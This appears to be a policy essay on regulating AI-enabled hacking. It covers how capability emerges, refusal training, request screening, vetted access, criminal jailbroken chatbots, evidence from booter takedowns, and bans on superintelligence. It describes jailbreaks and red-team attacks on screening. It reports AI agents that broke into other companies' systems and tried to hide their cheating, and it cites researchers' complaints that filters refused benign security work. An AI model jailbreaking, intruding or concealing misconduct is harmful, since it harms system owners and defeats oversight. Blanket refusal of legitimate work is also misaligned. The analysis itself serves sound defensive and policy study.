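Hacking uses many of the same abilities as ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model must work out what a program does and compare that with what its author intended, as a programmer does when debugging. It must then find an input that makes the program fail, as a software tester does. Turning the failure into control of the computer takes more specialised knowledge, but it also takes the ability to keep working on a long technical problem, which companies train for because customers pay for it. If a developer removed all these abilities, the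 model could no longer work as a coding assistant.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, provides better evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing before release, says the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. The table compares its test results with those of the earlier Opus 4.8 and of Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards switched off.

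| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits for those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Complete exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

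Opus 5 learned to hack even though Anthropic left out security training. It produced 99 complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with two from its predecessor. A law that only banned training models to hack would probably have allowed Anthropic to release Opus 5.

But the table also shows that hacking involves more than one skill. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them, although the two models scored similarly on many tests of other abilities. These results suggest that the programmer Andrew O'Shei goes too far when he writes that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it.

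The gap matters because exploitation worried Anthropic most. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working components of an attack and combine them into a complete attack. This ability was one of the company's main reasons for restricting the model. If developers could hold back the ability to exploit flaws and keep the ability to find them, defenders would lose relatively little.

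Anthropic attributes the gap to its decision not to train Opus 5 on offensive tasks, SecurityWeek reported. That may be part of the reason, but Mythos Preview became very good at writing exploits without such training. The gap could instead come from another trait of the Mythos models, such as their size or amount of general training.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber specifically to find and validate exploitable flaws, and released it to selected customers in November 2026. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw, it scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. It also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Specialised training probably accounts for some of the improvement,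 in which case skipping it makes a developer's model less useful to criminals. But GPT-6 Cyber is also built on a newer general model, GPT-6 Astra, so the fairest comparison would be between those two.

Holding back a model's ability to write exploits would do much less to protect badly defended organisations, because an intruder who finds a reused password doesn't need a new browser exploit. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Starting from inside one of these networks, Opus 5 completed the attack in eight of ten attempts, about as well as the Mythos models. It could not complete the attack on a better protected network, but it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. The institute cautions that its networks are small and that nobody actively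 defends them.

No developer has shown that it can remove hacking ability from a strong general-purpose model while keeping the model good at programming. A law that required this would in practice ban the strongest coding models. The separation between finding flaws and exploiting them is promising but too uncertain to write into a statute.

### Training the model to refuse

If the skill has to stay, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests to use it. The developer collects harmful and harmless requests, with good responses to each, and rewards the model for declining the harmful requests and helping with the rest. This is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data, and the developer can correct mistakes in the next version.

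Anthropic tests its models' refusals in seven languages and 16 policy areas, including many subjects besides hacking. Without the company's additional screening, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.3% of clearly harmful requests and wrongly refused only 0.09% of harmless ones. Nearly 4% of the harmful requests got some help, which is a lot if people can ask again. The failures were concentrated in requests presented as fiction or a mock-up.

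Hacking is particularly hard to handle with refusal training because a penetration tester and an intruder may make exactly the same request, and the model can't verify that the system's owner has given permission. Users can lie if the model asks, and refusing everyone would also block legitimate testers.

Refusals might occasionally help a victim directly. Euronews' *Could 'banned topics' be the secret to stopping AI hackers?* (2026) raised the possibility that mentioning a subject the attacking AI is not allowed to discuss could halt the attack. This would work only if the attacker's model still refuses such subjects, and people can undo the safeguards of an open-weight model.

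### Screening requests and answers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also have separate software check what goes in and comes out. Anthropic does this in two stages. A small detector called a probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. Whatever it flags goes to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. Screening everything with the larger model would cost far more.

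According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Patching a known flaw is benign, while writing an exploit is high-risk dual use. Because the categories blur into each other, the company also blocks some requests that are probably fine, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic explains that a wider margin stops more criminals but also interrupts more honest work.

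When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set this margin wider than for earlier models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 hands risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Ordinary customers effectively lose access to most of the extra hacking ability, though it remains in the weights. No other method has come as close to removing hacking ability from a frontier model while leaving the model useful for other work.

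Security researchers soon complained about the restrictions. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force team, wrote that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. SC Media reported both complaints and said that Anthropic itself had called the restrictions stricter than ideal. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that the company expected the filters, which also cover biology and chemistry, to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it began keeping data from its strongest models for 30 days.

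Some false alarms are unavoidable, because crime is rare compared with lawful work. Suppose that a company screens 1,000,000 security-related sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are invented, but the proportions matter more than the exact numbers:

- malicious sessions stopped: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
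- lawful sessions blocked: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- share of flags that are right: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

More than nine in ten flagged sessions are therefore lawful, even though the filter classifies about 99% of sessions correctly. It also misses fifty malicious sessions. For half of the flagged sessions to be malicious, the filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand lawful sessions.

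A second check greatly reduces the number of lawful sessions blocked. If it also catches 95% of the malicious sessions that reach it and clears 90% of the lawful ones, about 900 malicious and 1,000 lawful sessions remain blocked, so nearly half of the blocked sessions are now malicious. However, the number of malicious sessions that get through rises from 50 to almost 100. These figures assume that the two checks' errors are independent, which is optimistic when a company trains both on similar examples.

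A filter can be worth having even if most of its flags are wrong. If each wrongly blocked session wastes $20 of somebody's time, the 9,990 mistakes cost about $200,000. The first filter is still worthwhile if the sessions it stops would each have caused more than about $210 of damage on average. But it would be a terrible basis for closing accounts or calling the police, since nine of every ten people it flagged would be innocent. A law that requires screening should therefore specify what a company must do after a flag, because sending a request to a weaker model harms an innocent user much less than reporting them to the authorities.

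Criminals can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Attempts are not independent in practice, and a company that notices the first few can look at the account more closely. Still, the ability to retry is another reason to judge screening by how much trouble it causes criminals over time, and a legal duty to block every malicious request would be impossible to meet.

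Anthropic relaxed its screening in July. Opus 5 lets all users look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but still blocks them from looking for flaws in compiled programs, which companies usually ship. Anthropic's reasoning is that defenders normally have their own source code and attackers often don't. The company expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz noted that the share of tasks that set off the filters on FrontierBench, a general test of ability, fell from 42% to 5%. He also noticed that the rule favours companies that share only compiled programs. The source code of open-source software is public, so an attacker can ask the model to examine it as easily as a volunteer can.

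Outside testers found the screening hard to get past. One firm spent about 100 hours attacking an early version of Opus 5 and completed one of its assigned tasks, using a technique that Anthropic did not expect to work widely. Two other firms completed none. Criminals will have much longer than 100 hours, and Anthropic does not expect the filters to be perfect.

### Access for vetted defenders

Screening works better if the company knows who its lawful users are. Suppose checked professionals account for 500,000 of the lawful sessions in the example above, and the company exempts them. The first filter would then block 4,990 lawful sessions instead of 9,990, and the share of correct flags would rise from 8.7% to 16%. Tiered access does roughly this, and also lets a company restrict its strongest models to those professionals.

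OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May. When asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered alternatives such as a tool to check whether a system was affected. For a vetted defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run the exploit against somebody's live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, would also run it against a live server. Vetted users still could not use GPT-5.5 to steal passwords or deploy malware.

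OpenAI trained an earlier Cyber model mainly to refuse less, so the name was a little misleading. It scored 81.9% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for the ordinary model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber for additional skill, and rates its hacking ability as "Critical" on the company's own scale, up from "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* explains that customers must belong to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's highest level of security access, and get additional approval for the model.

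Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic paid for $100 million of their use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

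Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants must prove who they are, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their own accounts. Independent researchers and software maintainers can apply as individuals, but only for the Defense tier. Anthropic and the US government together review each new organisation for Specialized Access. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and Anthropic can withdraw access.

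Everyone else can still use Anthropic's general models to review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in their own source code, but the filters may interrupt them when they analyse malware or test whether an exploit works. Anthropic may turn down an organisation whose main business isn't defence or whose identity it can't confirm. It is also cautious about organisations in places where somebody could force them to hand over access, and about those that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions are sensible but could exclude an honest security firm because of its country or customers.

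The security company Suzu Labs objected to this kind of arrangement as soon as Anthropic introduced an earlier version in April. Its *The Wall Around Claude 4.7 Does Not Extend to Dread* (2026) argued that the wall was "in the wrong place" and that nobody had settled who decides which defenders deserve access. At present the AI companies mostly decide, and they have reason to admit paying customers and to refuse anyone whose misuse might embarrass them.

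In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) worries about people who maintain free software without a corporate security budget. Large companies that depend on their code get the best tools first, while the maintainers have to deal with the flaws those tools uncover. Donations and individual applications help a little, but a volunteer in Anthropic's lowest tier doesn't have the same tools as a bank in the highest, even if the bank runs the volunteer's code.

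Others doubt that the restrictions are necessary. Epoch AI, a research group, reported the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. That is a fair reason to distrust the more dramatic warnings, but it doesn't show that vetting is pointless, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and its own programme for vetted users.

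If a legislature required tiered access, a company rejecting a security researcher would start to resemble a licensing body refusing a professional licence. The law would then need public criteria for admission and a way to appeal, ideally to someone outside the company. It could also require developers to give maintainers of widely used free software the same access as the large companies that depend on their code.

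## Enforcing a ban on criminal AI tools

A ban on criminal AI tools works only on people whom authorities can find and order to stop. Who those people are depends on which tools criminals use, and these have changed a lot since the first criminal chatbots appeared in 2023.

### What criminals use

In 2023, sellers on hacking forums began advertising chatbots with names like WormGPT, FraudGPT and Evil-GPT. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of these products, found 14 commercial services in a search of nine underground markets and forums. On Poe and FlowGPT, public sites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model, it found another 198 chatbots that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites.

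These tools involved very little new AI. All 198 public chatbots ran on one of five existing models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. Nearly all relied on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. At least four of the commercial services sent their customers' questions to OpenAI's models. Another pointed to a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 that somebody had altered so that it wouldn't refuse requests.

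Some sellers cheated the criminals who bought their AI tools. Researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never got access to any of them. WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses still received $28,325 in less than two months. The most expensive subscription cost $199 a month, half the price of a conventional computer worm on similar forums.

Criminal chatbots soon lost their novelty. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025 from a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million cybercrime forum posts. They read about 3,200 of the discussions closely and later extended the work to July 2026. Forum members often asked for free access to criminal chatbots and speculated about what the tools could do, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. One developer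 who shut down such a product admitted that anyone could do as well or better with ordinary ChatGPT and a well-known jailbreak.

From early 2024, members' interest moved to ordinary products, and they traded jailbreaks that worked on the main commercial chatbots. By the end of that year, a new jailbreak usually worked for a week at most. In 2026 many began using Claude, mainly for the same general programming as other users. They also buy and sell accounts because they keep hitting usage limits.

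Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, surveyed 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five specialised markets. Posts about AI tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*. Most of the offers were for jailbroken or stolen AI services, and a stolen ChatGPT account cost as little as 10 cents. Halcyon has a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat, and the posts don't show how many tools were sold. But its finding about what sellers offer agrees with the Cambridge study.

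Nobody has published a recent figure for the share of criminal AI tools that are thin layers over someone else's model, but nearly all of them probably depend on a model that a legitimate company or research group trained. Hughes and colleagues think essentially nobody in the underground could develop a frontier model. They describe WormGPT as a jailbroken model, although Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser gave it as an example of a system that criminals had built from scratch. The Cambridge evidence comes from forums that anyone can join, however, so professional gangs may have better tools that they don't discuss there.

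### Whom a duty can reach

Sellers are the obvious target, and there are few of them. Lin and colleagues traced the services they found to 11 vendor accounts. Finding the person behind an account is harder. Whoever registered BadGPT's web address hid their details, as did the registrant of the address in Switzerland that EscapeGPT ran from. An investigator may not know which country's police to call. Sellers also keep backup outlets. Kaiser described how a Telegram bot goes on selling when a website closes, and how a forum thread stays up when Telegram bans the channel.

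Model providers are much easier to find. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in the United States, and a product built on their models stops working when they cut it off. Of the nine commercial services that the researchers obtained, five had stopped working by March 2024, three of them because OpenAI had retired the old models they ran on. OpenAI closed these three unintentionally, but no police force is known to have closed as many criminal chatbots in the same period. The sellers could have moved to a newer model but apparently didn't think it worth the trouble. A seller with more customers would probably make the effort, so a provider would have to keep looking for the same product under new accounts.

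Regulators could also enforce a ban through the sites that host chatbots or models. Poe belongs to Quora, an American company, and can read the instructions added to a model, which are often the best evidence of what the product is for. The researchers reported the malicious chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT in autumn 2023, but the following March 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available. A demonstration copy of one paid service, XXXGPT, stayed on Poe for at least eight months in breach of the site's own rules. A legal deadline for removal after a valid report, like the 48 hours that American platforms have for intimate images, would suit these hosts.

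Payment firms can hurt a criminal business without knowing who runs it. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts belonging to booters, websites that attack other websites for a fee. The booters' revenue fell sharply, but they switched to cryptocurrency. Sellers of criminal chatbots have mostly used cryptocurrency from the start. A duty to cut them off would therefore have to fall on the companies that process cryptocurrency payments for shops, and on the exchanges where sellers turn their earnings into ordinary money. Only some of these companies are in countries that cooperate with investigators. But Bitcoin and Ethereum payments are public, which is how researchers could add up WormGPT's income from 84 transactions.

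People who resell access to legitimate models can be anywhere, but the access they sell always runs through a server that the provider controls. The provider can close a stolen account at once without showing that a buyer planned a crime, because no buyer had permission to use it. Microsoft has gone further and sued a group that resold unlawful access to its AI services. A civil suit lets a company act without waiting for a prosecutor, and the standard of proof is lower than for a criminal charge. Resellers also help enforcers by cheating buyers. Since January 2026, forum members have increasingly complained about sellers who take money for Claude accounts that don't exist.

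End users are usually found last. A provider's records may identify careless customers, and police who seize a shop may get its list of buyers. Many buyers probably are careless. When researchers recorded visits to booter sites after police had seized them, only about 2% came through a public proxy or similar service that would hide the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. But a ban on tools adds little against end users, because most of what they might do with the tools is already illegal.

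### Models that nobody can switch off

Almost all of these duties assume that a company is still involved when the criminal uses the model. With an open-weight model, the last company involved may have been the one that hosted the download a year earlier.

The developer can act only before release, by filtering the training data or deciding not to publish the weights. A national law may not be able to compel a developer in another country to do either. Forum members told each other that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, had lighter safeguards than American ones. A model-sharing site can remove a copy that someone has trained on ransomware and advertised to criminals. This makes the model harder for beginners to find, but anyone who already has a copy can upload it again under another name.

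A ban is somewhat easier to enforce through the hardware that models run on. The strongest open-weight models need more computing power than most people have at home, so many users rent a server or pay a company that runs the model for them. These companies have bank accounts and customers' details, and a law could require them to act on reports of abuse. Doing more would be hard, because they would face the same screening difficulties as frontier companies, usually with less money and with competitors abroad that don't screen at all.

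Until recently the main protection was that open-weight models weren't very good. When jailbreaks for commercial models became unreliable, forum members turned to open-weight models they could run offline, but Hughes and colleagues report that these were slower, needed a lot of computing power and were generally far less useful. By November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was describing the open models attackers used as "cheap" and "capable". An enforcement plan that relies on free models working badly for criminals is therefore already out of date, at least for the fairly simple attacks the NCSC described.

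### What happened when police closed booters

No one has yet measured the effect of a police operation against criminal AI tools. The best substitute is evidence from the long campaign against booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for perhaps $10 to $20 a month. The customer enters a target, and the booter floods it with so much traffic that it goes offline.

Booters have a lot in common with criminal chatbots. They sell subscriptions to people with few technical skills, and they claim a lawful purpose, testing how much traffic a server can take. Many small booters have no equipment of their own and pass their customers' orders to a larger one, much as a criminal chatbot passes questions to someone else's model.

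Researchers can count the attacks fairly well. In one common method of attack, a booter sends small requests to badly configured computers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so that the much larger replies go to the victim. Researchers run decoy computers that look badly configured and record the attacks that booters try to send through them. Many booters also display a running total of their attacks to impress customers.

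In December 2018 the FBI announced that it had arrested three booter operators and seized 15 web addresses. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the following weeks with five years of attack records and found that attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter was soon running again at a new address. A later study estimated that recovery took about six weeks.

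The police ran a bigger operation in December 2022, seizing 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating, and arresting several alleged operators. They seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned visitors who tried to register. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results with four separate datasets. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, which gave them unusually good access but also some stake in the outcome.

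Attacks rise and fall with the school year and the holidays, so comparing the totals before and after the takedown would be misleading. The researchers instead fitted a model that predicts each week's attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, with an extra term, *b*, for the weeks after the takedown. The expected number of attacks in those weeks is multiplied by e^*b*. For the first set of decoys, *b* was −0.499, and e^−0.499 is about 0.61, so there were 39% fewer attacks than the model would have predicted without the takedown. The last column below applies the same calculation to all four sources.

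| Source | Weekly attacks before December 2022 | Weekly attacks after | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Data from the company NETSCOUT, for the method booters use most | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20–40%. The true effect of enforcement may be smaller, because attacks often dip around Christmas and no model can perfectly separate that dip from the effect of enforcement. All four sources show that attacks fell and that the effect lasted about six weeks at most. A 30% cut for six weeks prevents as many attacks as normally happen in 1.8 weeks, or about 3.5% of a year's total.

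Repeating the seizures in May 2023 had no statistically significant effect in any of the data. All 11 booters came back, typically within two days, and nine had been seized before. Their operators had apparently learned to keep a new address ready.

The first operation did far more damage to individual booters than to the trade as a whole. Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned. Those that did lost 80–90% of their visitors, even though their new addresses closely resembled the old ones. A few operators openly gave up, and one advertised the booter's source code for sale. Some of their customers carried on, however. The two largest booters survived both rounds of seizures but didn't grow much faster than before, and the recovery in attacks came from new, smaller booters.

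Two cheaper measures worked surprisingly well. In October 2016 Hack Forums, where many booters found their customers, closed its booter section and banned booter advertisements after its owner spoke by telephone with an FBI agent. Attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks, longer than after any of the mass seizures. Then, from December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped increasing while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. By contrast, Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from well-publicised trials and sentences.

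The evidence from booters is encouraging for a ban on advertising criminal AI tools, because beginners have to find a tool before they can use it. It is less encouraging for stopping gangs, who already know where to buy. Many booter customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and a warning may be enough to put them off.

### Pirated copies of a lawful tool

The campaign against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike seems to have had a more lasting effect. Security testers use the program, which is sold by the American company Fortra, to imitate an intruder inside a client's network. Criminals have used copies with the licence check removed to spread malware, including ransomware.

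In April 2023 Fortra joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, to get rid of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike. They sued the people behind the copies and went after the servers that ran them. In July 2024 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that it had taken down nearly 600 Cobalt Strike servers linked to crime, SecurityWeek reported. According to Fortra, by early 2025 the partners had seized more than 200 malicious web addresses, and the number of unauthorised copies in circulation had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had also automated much of the work of finding a pirated copy, checking it and notifying the company that hosted it. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) says this had cut the time attackers could use a copy in the United States to less than a week.

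If the figures are right, this was a much bigger success than the booter seizures and lasted far longer. But they come from the company that owns the product, and they measure copies of a program rather than break-ins, so we can't tell whether the intruders gave up or changed software. Several other programs do a similar job, and some, such as Sliver, are free, so the use of one tool could fall by 80% with almost no fall in crime.

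The campaign had two advantages that enforcers of AI bans should look for. It ran continuously, whereas the police left booters alone for months or years at a time. It also didn't require anyone to work out what a user intended. Fortra knows who has a licence, and an unlicensed copy is unlawful even if the person running it claims to be a security tester. Using a stolen AI account is likewise unlawful whatever the user intends, and a provider could search for stolen accounts continuously and largely automatically. Enforcers can't apply the same test to open-weight models, because everyone who downloads one from its developer has permission to use it.

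### What a ban could have changed in autumn 2026

On November 3, 2026, the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned that Britain faced the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Most of his evidence concerned flaws that defenders had found and fixed. Linux kernel developers alone had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

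Three weeks later the agency did report a rise. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three of its specialists described attacks that had become more common since September. The agency called the increase "marked" but doesn't seem to have given a number, so it is hard to compare with anything. The rise could also partly reflect investigators getting better at recognising AI-assisted attacks.

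Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security testers used them first. Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, was reportedly used in an October incident that compromised the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. An attacker connects the framework to a cheap open model, or to a commercial one through an illegal reseller. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploit or the techniques the tools give them, but the attackers are faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent.

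If the offence drafted earlier, against AI products designed or adapted primarily for crime, had been in force all year, it would not have covered a framework originally made for security testing, even if most of its users were now criminals. It would have covered someone who repackaged such a framework and advertised it to ransomware gangs, but attackers could still have downloaded the original. It would not have affected the open models. Selling access to stolen accounts was already illegal in most countries.

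A stricter ban that covered the frameworks themselves would have reached more of the tools used in these attacks. It would also have taken those frameworks away from the testers they were made for, while criminals kept the copies they had. The NCSC expects particular tools to "come and go" anyway, and named five besides Artex.

Resellers are the most promising target in this account. If providers and police had shut them down as persistently as Fortra pursued pirated copies, some attackers would have lost access to the strongest commercial models. Many would presumably have switched to open models, which the NCSC lists as the alternative. The benefit of closing resellers would therefore have depended on how far open models lagged behind commercial ones at the time, and that gap may not matter for attacks on old, well-known weaknesses.

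A ban would probably have changed little this autumn. The agency thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. It also notes that these frameworks are "noisy", because they try so many things that defenders can easily spot them, though that would change if someone wrote a quieter one. Both points suggest that a government with a limited budget would have prevented more break-ins by helping hospitals and councils repair their systems than by prosecuting sellers.

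### How an enforcer could tell whether a ban is working

An enforcer needs to start measuring prices and attacks at least a year before a ban takes effect, because both vary a lot over a year even when the law stays the same.

Prices are the quickest way to check whether enforcement is working, because anything it makes scarce should become more expensive. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring how well safeguards work by tracking what people charge for AI-made nudes of real women. In 2023 one forum seller charged a dollar a picture. For hacking, an enforcer could track the price of a working stolen account for a frontier model, or of a week's access to a jailbroken one. In early 2026 accounts sold for 10 cents each, so they were plainly not scarce. A falling price is harder to interpret, because it can also mean that buyers have found something better for free, so the enforcer would also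 have to track what open-weight models can do.

Judging a takedown by a single measure of how services recover can be misleading. After the first big round of booter seizures in 2022, more than half of the booters came back, typically within a day. They had only a fraction of their earlier visitors, but the total number of attacks then recovered anyway. For AI tools, it would make sense to record how many products return, how soon, how many customers they recover, and whether they now run on a model that no provider can switch off. If most of them move to open-weight models, closing them a second time will be much harder.

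The volume of attacks matters most and is the hardest to measure. Decoys across the internet record denial-of-service attacks, but break-ins are harder to count because many companies never report them. Decoys can also record attempted break-ins, though, and those made with noisy AI frameworks should be fairly easy to recognise for now. An enforcer should use several independent counts, as the booter researchers did, and compare them with the levels expected from the season and the trend. Comparing countries also helps. The effect of the British search advertisements was visible only because attacks on other countries kept growing. If several countries pass the same ban, they could start enforcing it at different times so that researchers can compare attacks in countries with and without enforcement.

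If a ban frightens off honest researchers, crime figures won't show it, and the flaws those researchers would have reported will surface only much later. To detect the problem sooner, an enforcer could count the testing tools that developers withdraw from public sites, and ask software companies how many flaws outsiders report and how many of those outsiders work for an employer that supports them. Providers could publish how often they refuse access to security researchers and reverse the decision on appeal. If reports from volunteers fall while reports from large security firms hold steady, the ban is probably driving away people who can't afford a lawyer.

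## Banning kinds of AI system instead of uses

A system ban prohibits AI systems with listed traits, even if the company that builds one means well, keeps it on its own servers and never sells it. An application ban, by contrast, applies only when someone misuses AI or equips others to misuse it.

### Why supporters think bans on uses come too late

A law against a harmful use usually applies only after someone has built the system, and often after someone has been hurt. Supporters of system bans think this is too late for a sufficiently capable AI, because if it escaped its developer's control, people might be unable to stop it or repair the damage.

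Supporters of banning kinds of AI system can now cite actual incidents. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other companies' systems. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents were taking part in a safety exercise, so there was no criminal customer to prosecute or product to take off the market.

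Some supporters of system bans expect AI to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from a book which argues that superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would do so, and considers what governments should do even if the chance were "only" 10%. Anyone who accepts either estimate would see little use in longer prison sentences for misuse, because nobody would survive to impose them. Narayanan doubts that AI is anywhere close to an intelligence explosion, in which it improves itself so quickly that years of progress take months. But the case for a system ban doesn't require extinction to be likely, only that developers can't rule out a mistake that nobody could undo.

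### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed one of the more detailed schemes. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, complains that "human-level AI" is too vague to be useful, since it doesn't say which humans or which abilities. He prefers to ask how much a system has of three properties:

- autonomy, or how independently it acts
- generality, or how broad and adaptable it is
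- intelligence, or how competent it is at cognitive tasks

The initials spell AGI, and Aguirre reserves that term for a system that has all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks the combination is what makes humans so effective, and that a machine with all three could replace people altogether. Because he sees the danger in the combination, he would close the "gates" to such systems and let companies build almost anything else, which he calls "Tool AI".

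The examples below mostly come from Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay.

| System | Autonomous? | General? | Highly intelligent? | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No | Among the least problematic |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No | Among the least problematic |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | No | No | Yes | Among the least problematic |
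| Expert system that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Useful, but riskier and harder to manage |
| Full AGI or superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody should build it for now |

A tool can still be dangerous, as Aguirre illustrates by comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Both can injure their owner, but only the tiger is inherently unsafe. He wants people to make the important decisions, and he wants any autonomous part of a system to come with a guarantee that includes a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers already publish such figures in other safety-critical fields. For AI, he hopes that mathematical proofs about software will eventually provide them, though so far such proofs have mostly been limited to short programs and simple properties.

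Aguirre would enforce the ban mainly by controlling computing power. Companies would have to account for the computing power they use, with hard caps on the amounts used to train a model and to run it. Security features built into AI chips would enforce the caps alongside legal rules, which he considers practical because only a handful of companies make such chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. More limited systems would be exempt from strict liability, which would give companies a commercial reason to avoid combining all three.

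He admits that the scheme has drawbacks, including slower progress in medicine, but replies that humanity can build AGI later if it still wants to. He is less certain that people can manage the tools, answering "a clear...maybe". His optimism applied to systems about as powerful as the best of early 2025, and the agents of late 2026 are much more powerful.

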